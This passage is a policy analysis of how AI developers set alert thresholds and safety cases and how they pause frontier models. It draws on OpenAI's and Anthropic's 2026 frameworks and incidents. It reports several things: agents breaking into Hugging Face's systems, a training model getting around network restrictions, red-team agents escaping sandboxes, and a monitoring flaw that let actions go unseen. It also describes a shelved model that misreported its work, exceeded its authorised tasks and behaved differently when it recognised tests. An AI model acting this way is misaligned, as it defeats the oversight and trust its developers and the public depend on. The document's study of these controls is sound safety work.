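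Anthropic applied this reasoning when it released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards without having established that the model required them. These safeguards made the model harder to steal and harder to use for making weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe biological harm. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general pattern that year of developers adding safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

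It is hard to say whether either precaution was necessary, because a safeguard that works can look needless afterwards, as a self-negating warning does.

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg, 2025). That is a sensible way to prepare safeguards, but a label given to every new model cannot distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest.

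### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

The clearest example so far is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release in the summer of 2026. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

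After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of capability. It announced the finding on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, that is, to carry out tasks with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

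Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

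A company that waited for proof would have kept its weaker controls for those 25 days while running a model that could already do all this. The case therefore supports the rule-out test, at least for precautions that a company can reverse. But it doesn't show how often the test is wrong, and OpenAI judged its own model.

OpenAI also reverses the burden of proof on a smaller scale. When a monitor reports that a model may have crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Without a deadline, the model could keep working for as long as the investigation lasted.

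After OpenAI decided that Astra was dangerous, it had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough for release, and it concluded that they were. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this layer of protection, so the argument for release depended on the other layers. A list of test scores cannot show whether all the layers together are sufficient.

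### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. The developer first describes the system and where it will run. The developer then states a main claim, such as "this model will not help anyone attack a power grid", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. Reviewers look for gaps, and somebody decides whether the argument is good enough. If new evidence undermines one of the smaller claims, the developer has to reopen the case.

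*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able to, the developer can argue that controls would stop it or that it can be trusted not to try. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved credible. A rule-out test checks the first argument. After Astra's Critical designation, OpenAI could no longer make this argument about cyberattacks and had to rely on controls and the model's behaviour, which are harder to test.

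OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation safety cases would be difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

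The fullest account of the guidelines is by 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation would have to cover three things:

- **Training:** people and automated tools check the training data and the scoring, so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating.
- **Containment:** teams repeatedly attack the closed environment in which the model runs to find ways out, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter.
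- **Monitoring:** if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

A member of another team would write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could stop the run. Auditors would have enough access to check the argument. OpenAI would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

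The veto sets a demanding standard because a single doubtful leader can halt the run. The dissenting report also addresses a problem Grabo knew well, the career risk of objecting, by making it somebody's job to object. But the dissenter and the leaders all work for the company that wants the model.

The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside the company or its release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out.

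OpenAI seems to have put at least part of the plan into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a control system that requires an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. The software that runs the model requests permission from the control system before each response. For frontier research, if the control system fails, all requests stop until it recovers. This design enforces the reversed burden of proof automatically, but the software can check only that someone approved the justification, not whether it was sound.

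In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, want to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases. Safety cases call for caution partly because a document can have all the right parts and still contain a weak argument. Engineers who certify an aircraft can draw on decades of experience with wings and engines, whereas AI developers are often arguing about behaviour they first saw a few months ago.

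### Why nobody can prove that the danger is absent

The reversed burden has the same weakness as the original one, because nobody can fully prove that a model will never do something dangerous.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. The difference is impressive, but Astra may still pose some risk. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, evaluators can be 95% confident only that it would misbehave in fewer than about 1% of similar cases, which still allows for nearly 10,000 attempts in a million cases.

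Real use may also differ from the tests. A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which is why OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to watch for this. Evidence about one model may also not apply to the next. According to Mowshowitz's post, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to act without permission.

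An evaluator who assumes that a model could be hiding anything will repeat the analysts' mistake over Iraq and never have grounds to remove the safeguards. Evaluators need tests that a deceptive model would probably fail, and a standard of proof below certainty. OpenAI's standard is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it.

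### When the developer supplies the evidence

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It knows the model best, can afford the tests and will profit from the release. Governments similarly require drug companies to supply evidence from trials before they can sell a new medicine.

But a developer that finds a danger also loses money and time by responding to it. OpenAI said its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The article argues that such commitments give a company a powerful incentive not to pause, even when its own safety researchers recommend pausing.

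Who tests a model affects how much a reassuring result is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If the capability is absent, any evaluator will report that 95% of the time. A developer with a strong interest in good news might not look very hard, and so miss the capability in 40% of the cases where it is present. If the developer reports that the capability is absent, the probability falls from 20% to about 9.5%. The same report from an independent evaluator who misses the capability only 10% of the time would lower it to about 2.6%. These figures are invented, but they show that independent testing can be valuable even if nobody lies.

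By the same reasoning, a developer's admissions deserve more weight than its reassurances. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although it had commercial reasons not to do either. A sceptic could answer that calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it, but it is harder to see how a company gains by admitting that its new model is deceptive.

Voluntary tests also cover only the developers that run them, so a careful company's rule-out test does nothing about tools that other developers release without safeguards. BISI reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had a high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source.

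### Proposals for law since September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Later proposals differ sharply over who would have to convince whom.

Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government for the most drastic step, blocking a model. Officials could do so if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Independent evaluators would report such a danger within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s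 proposed AI safety bill*.

Requiring strong evidence before the state can ban a product is reasonable, and the bill also includes less drastic measures, such as compulsory testing and publication of the results. The word "imminently" is the problem because it might prevent a court from acting until the danger was too close to stop, much like the "unambiguous warning" that Copple criticised in military plans. Letting judges order a short delay on weaker evidence would give them a more useful range of choices.

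Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that AI companies could pay the evaluators. The bill would allow this only if payment did not affect the evaluators' independence, which is hard to check from outside. The article also quotes Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said earlier in the year that the risks would remain unless companies had different incentives for what they test and how they fix problems.

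The Common Dreams article argues for licensing, which would require developers to satisfy a public authority before releasing a model. The table compares these proposals with California's law and OpenAI's own rules.

| Arrangement | Who must make the case | What they must show | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule-out test | The company's evaluators | The capability is absent | Safeguards apply |
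| OpenAI's training guidelines | The training team | The run is safe enough | Any senior reviewer can stop it |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, subject to government checks | How it manages the risks | The release can go ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department | Grave harm is imminent | The release can go ahead |
| Licensing | The developer | The model is safe enough to release | The release waits |

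Licensing would give the public the most protection if the regulator were competent, but it would also delay many harmless models. An agency that depended on companies for its expertise might approve dangerous models anyway. A government could reasonably license only the most capable models and require reports on the rest.

OpenAI's leaders moved closer to licensing when they proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit on capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, published on 1 December 2026. OpenAI had said in a separate post that international standards could define what counts as good evidence, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports.

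OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture some improvements in reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal software, and InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal does not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

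## Setting alert thresholds for AI risk

A limit on perplexity, like the one OpenAI proposed, restricts what a model can do. A government could instead set how much harm it is willing to risk and use that to decide what to allow, as regulators do for aircraft and nuclear plants.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold combines a probability with an amount of harm, for example a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a cyberattack costing at least $1 billion. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as breaking into well-protected computers without human help. A developer whose model crosses either threshold has to add safeguards or stop.

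*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at how other industries set risk limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

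AI companies had no comparable figures in 2024 and relied on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues thought companies should mostly keep doing so, because evaluators can test a capability much more reliably than they can estimate a risk. A risk estimate also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well their targets are defended, and there are few past incidents to learn from. But a capability matters only because of the harm it could lead to, so Koessler and colleagues advised companies to choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

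Suppose regulators will accept a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, and ten groups attempt one each year. It is then acceptable for a model to raise each group's chance of success by about 0.01 percentage points. Experts have to judge which test results correspond to that much help, and those results become the capability threshold. If safeguards would block 90% of the help, the threshold can be set at ten times as much help. If there are 100 groups rather than ten, it must be set at a tenth as much. Developers can't find out how many groups there are by testing the model, and intelligence agencies are more likely to know.

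Companies seem to have skipped the first part of this advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 10% for stating its risk tolerance in terms of scenarios and probabilities. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say how likely such harm must be before the risk is unacceptable.

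*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies another weakness in how most companies assess a new model: they compare it with existing models. If the limit is an increase in risk of one percentage point over the previous model, ten generations that each add half a point can add five points in total without any of them crossing it. Many thresholds also don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert.

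Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) partly addresses the problem of comparison. It commits Anthropic to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rival models make the company's contribution look small. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall assessment and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. This is closer to a risk threshold than a list of capabilities is, though Anthropic gives no probability at which it would stop.

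OpenAI now wants the industry's first shared threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This threshold is easier to apply than an estimate of catastrophic risk because developers can test their monitoring directly. It would still leave open how much harm a well-monitored model could do before anyone stopped it.

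### A ladder of responses

The graded formula for military alerts also works for AI risk. In this invented example, the probability is the chance that a model will cause serious harm if its developer does nothing.

| Step | Added cost | Added loss averted if the danger is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further testing | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Restricted release | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Halt to training | 100 | 400 | 25% |

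At a probability of 10%, the developer should test further and release the model only to selected customers, but does not need to halt training. The figure for testing assumes that someone will act on the results, since testing alone does not prevent harm.

People will dispute these costs. The next table shows how the thresholds change if a step costs twice as much as assumed, averts half as much, or both.

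| Step | Original threshold | Cost doubled or averted loss halved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further testing | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Restricted release | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Halt to training | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Two people who disagree this much can still agree to test whenever the probability is above 4%, but they will not agree about halting. At 30%, one would stop training, while the other would see no net gain in stopping even if disaster were certain. It makes sense to settle the inexpensive steps without waiting for agreement on halting.

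Competition can raise the threshold for halting, because a company that halts may lose customers, and a rival's model may still cause the harm that halting was meant to prevent. If lost business adds 40 units to the cost of halting, and rivals would cause half the harm anyway, the threshold rises from 25% to 70%.

Whether to make the second adjustment depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon can switch to a rival's model, so withholding one model may prevent little harm. But if the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, each developer's model adds to the total risk. Suppose three companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this way. If one halts and the others do not speed up in response, the total risk falls from about 14% to just under 10%, a reduction of almost a third.

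Who sets the thresholds matters as much as the estimates. A company pays most of the cost of its precautions but bears only part of the harm. If it counted only a tenth of the harm, it would restrict a release at 50% instead of 5%, and would never halt training. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set risk thresholds because they have more legitimacy and better incentives. Regulators have their own bias, though, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed and may never notice the benefits they delayed.

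For now the companies decide. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

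### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's earlier policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The company had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever anyone else did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger that required certainty about safety, which overstates the standard, since the policy required only an acceptable level of risk.

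Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with promises that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay development as needed in two situations:

- It has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
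- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic raised its threshold because of what it expected rivals to do, without claiming to have found its models safer than it had thought. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

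The change also shifts the benefit of the doubt toward continued development. Both promises require good evidence about competitors, but Anthropic says it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgment. A company can rarely show that no rival is about to catch up. When the evidence is unclear, neither promise clearly applies, and development can continue.

Anthropic's argument is strong against a long halt by one company, but weaker when a model is dangerous to the company running it, because a rival's recklessness does not make that model safer. On the risk of sabotage by its own systems, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the industry, but does not guarantee it.

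In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments it finds reasonable. He credits the earlier policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop their own frameworks. His complaint about discretion is fair, but a promise that the company would break under pressure was worth less than it seemed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

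Anthropic still delays some of its work. According to InfoCom, it postponed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, though it said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incidents.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and the early tests of Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several responses of different sizes. Right after the break-in, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited service and reviewed each project. Later it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs continued.

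The company did not say how much its stricter security cost in total, but it estimated that monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This ongoing monitoring may eventually cost more than a two-week pause.

On 20 September, a research model in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts applied, staff were about two hours late. The delay did not matter much while the model was only consulting a chatbot, but it could be disastrous during an attack.

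OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their closed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after repairs.

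OpenAI reported that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. This standard is sensible because it does not require proof that escape is impossible, but OpenAI both chose the standard and judged whether it had met it. On 22 October, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

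Both pauses came after agents had escaped. They fit Betts's observation that leaders put off burdensome responses, and they do not show that OpenAI would halt training because of an estimate alone. OpenAI did impose stricter controls because it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra, but these rank below a pause on the ladder of responses.

Competition did not prevent either pause. OpenAI later said that the September pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Concern about rivals may have shortened the pauses, but nobody outside the company can tell.

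### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, without needing evidence that the model had harmed anyone. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

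Outsiders cannot easily judge where that bar was. The model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI also wanted the model to persist when a task became difficult, but had to weigh that against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour.

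OpenAI gave up a planned launch just before its annual developer conference. But it already had GPT-6 Astra to offer, so customers lost only an improvement. OpenAI also had some commercial reason to shelve the new model, because a model that misreports its own work is a worse product. Both facts reduced the harm to OpenAI of shelving the model, so the decision required less evidence. A company with no earlier model to sell might have decided differently.

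### How AI differs from an army at the border

A developer can test a model thousands of times, whereas an analyst watching an army sees each crisis only once, but repeated tests help much less if the model recognises them. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 5% of realistic cases and a safe one never would. The dangerous model has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 realistic tests. If it recognises 90 of them and behaves well in those, its chance of passing all 100 rises to about 60%. An evaluator who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should therefore lower that estimate only to about 13% after it passes.

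A model might also behave worse when it detects a test, if it then treats its actions as having no real effects. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks through software suppliers in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that OpenAI's usual safeguards were not in use, and that the institute thought awareness of the simulation could have affected some of the behaviour. OpenAI's own test of attacks on surrounding security systems had ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results may be right, because the tests covered different kinds of attack. If an alert threshold had relied on only one of these tests, the choice of test would have determined which model was flagged as dangerous.

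The danger from an AI model usually has no date on which it will arrive or pass. A government can stand its army down when an enemy's troops go home, but a dangerous model does not become safe just because time passes, so its developer needs to decide in advance which repairs or test results will end a halt. A risk threshold also needs to specify the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but point out that developing a biological weapon could take several years and so fall outside that period.

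Harm from AI may also be gradual. By late October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that judges each incident separately may never reach a threshold defined by thousands of deaths, so it should also set a threshold for their combined harm. Small incidents also provide data for estimating risk, which major surprise attacks are too rare to supply.

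Restricting a model might also delay some of the good it could do, a loss that military alerts mostly don't involve. If halting training also delayed medical research, and the delay caused a loss of 60 units, the threshold in the ladder would rise from 25% to 40%. The 60 units cover only the loss from the delay, because the research can still happen later. Company revenue is a poor measure of this loss, because much of the benefit of a scientific discovery goes to people who never pay the developer.

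### Do thresholds stop too much or too little?

Capability thresholds can be too restrictive because they often don't account for how likely harm is. A model may be able to help with an attack that few people would attempt and that existing defences would stop. One threshold that proved too restrictive was in Anthropic's own policy, which required stronger safeguards once a model reached an early level of ability to replicate and act autonomously. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this automatic trigger with a requirement for more evaluation because it had concluded that the capability did not call for those safeguards.

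A halt can also delay safety work. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments, it had to prioritize safety and alignment projects. A careful company that falls far behind may lose influence over how others develop the technology, which is partly why Anthropic changed its pledge.

The events of July 2026 are better evidence that thresholds can trigger too few safeguards. OpenAI's framework required safeguards before release for models with a High capability, but required them during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI said that Astra, the first model it designated as Critical, was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so the models that carried out the attack were below the level that required safeguards during development. OpenAI has since required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable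 as GPT-5.6 Sol.

This record supports stricter controls on models still in training more clearly than it supports longer halts. Better isolation from the internet might well have prevented the break-in without stopping the research. The threshold for halting depends most on how much additional harm a longer halt would have prevented, which nobody has shown.

### Making a threshold hold

A company that fixes its response in advance has less room to decide, once a valuable model is ready, that the risk is acceptable after all, but it can still rewrite the rule. Anthropic's board can approve a change to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company does not have to publish the new version before the day it takes effect. A notice period of several months would make it harder to abandon a rule for the sake of one model. Betts's doubts about standing rules that require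 very expensive responses also apply here. A company is more likely to keep a rule that requires further testing, restricted access, and a decision by a set date on whether to halt.

Outside evaluators can check risk estimates that a company has reason to understate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that no one assessor can easily steer the final estimate. Anthropic requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. The review by METR and Redwood shows that reviewers also need time to test fixes, because an evaluator who finds a flaw but has to take the developer's word that it was fixed can say little about the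 current risk.

Reversible first steps let a company respond before the evaluators agree. OpenAI's project-by-project restart is a good model because harmless work could resume while riskier work waited. Some precautions are worth keeping permanently. In its account of its safeguards from November 2026, OpenAI says it should train its most advanced models with no live internet access. If this makes an escape attempt less likely to reach anyone, OpenAI can require stronger evidence before halting a training run, much as better border defences let a government wait longer before mobilising. Releasing a model for anyone to download can't be reversed, so that decision needs a stricter threshold.

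A published record of alerts and outcomes would improve all these arrangements. For each alert, a company could record the evidence, the estimated probability of harm, the response, its cost and what investigators later found. If the estimates are accurate, about five of every 50 alerts rated at 10% should prove real. Some entries would remain disputed, because a successful precaution can make a real danger look imaginary. Companies would have to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but they could still publish how many alerts staff dismissed within the 30-minute limit and how many of those later proved real.
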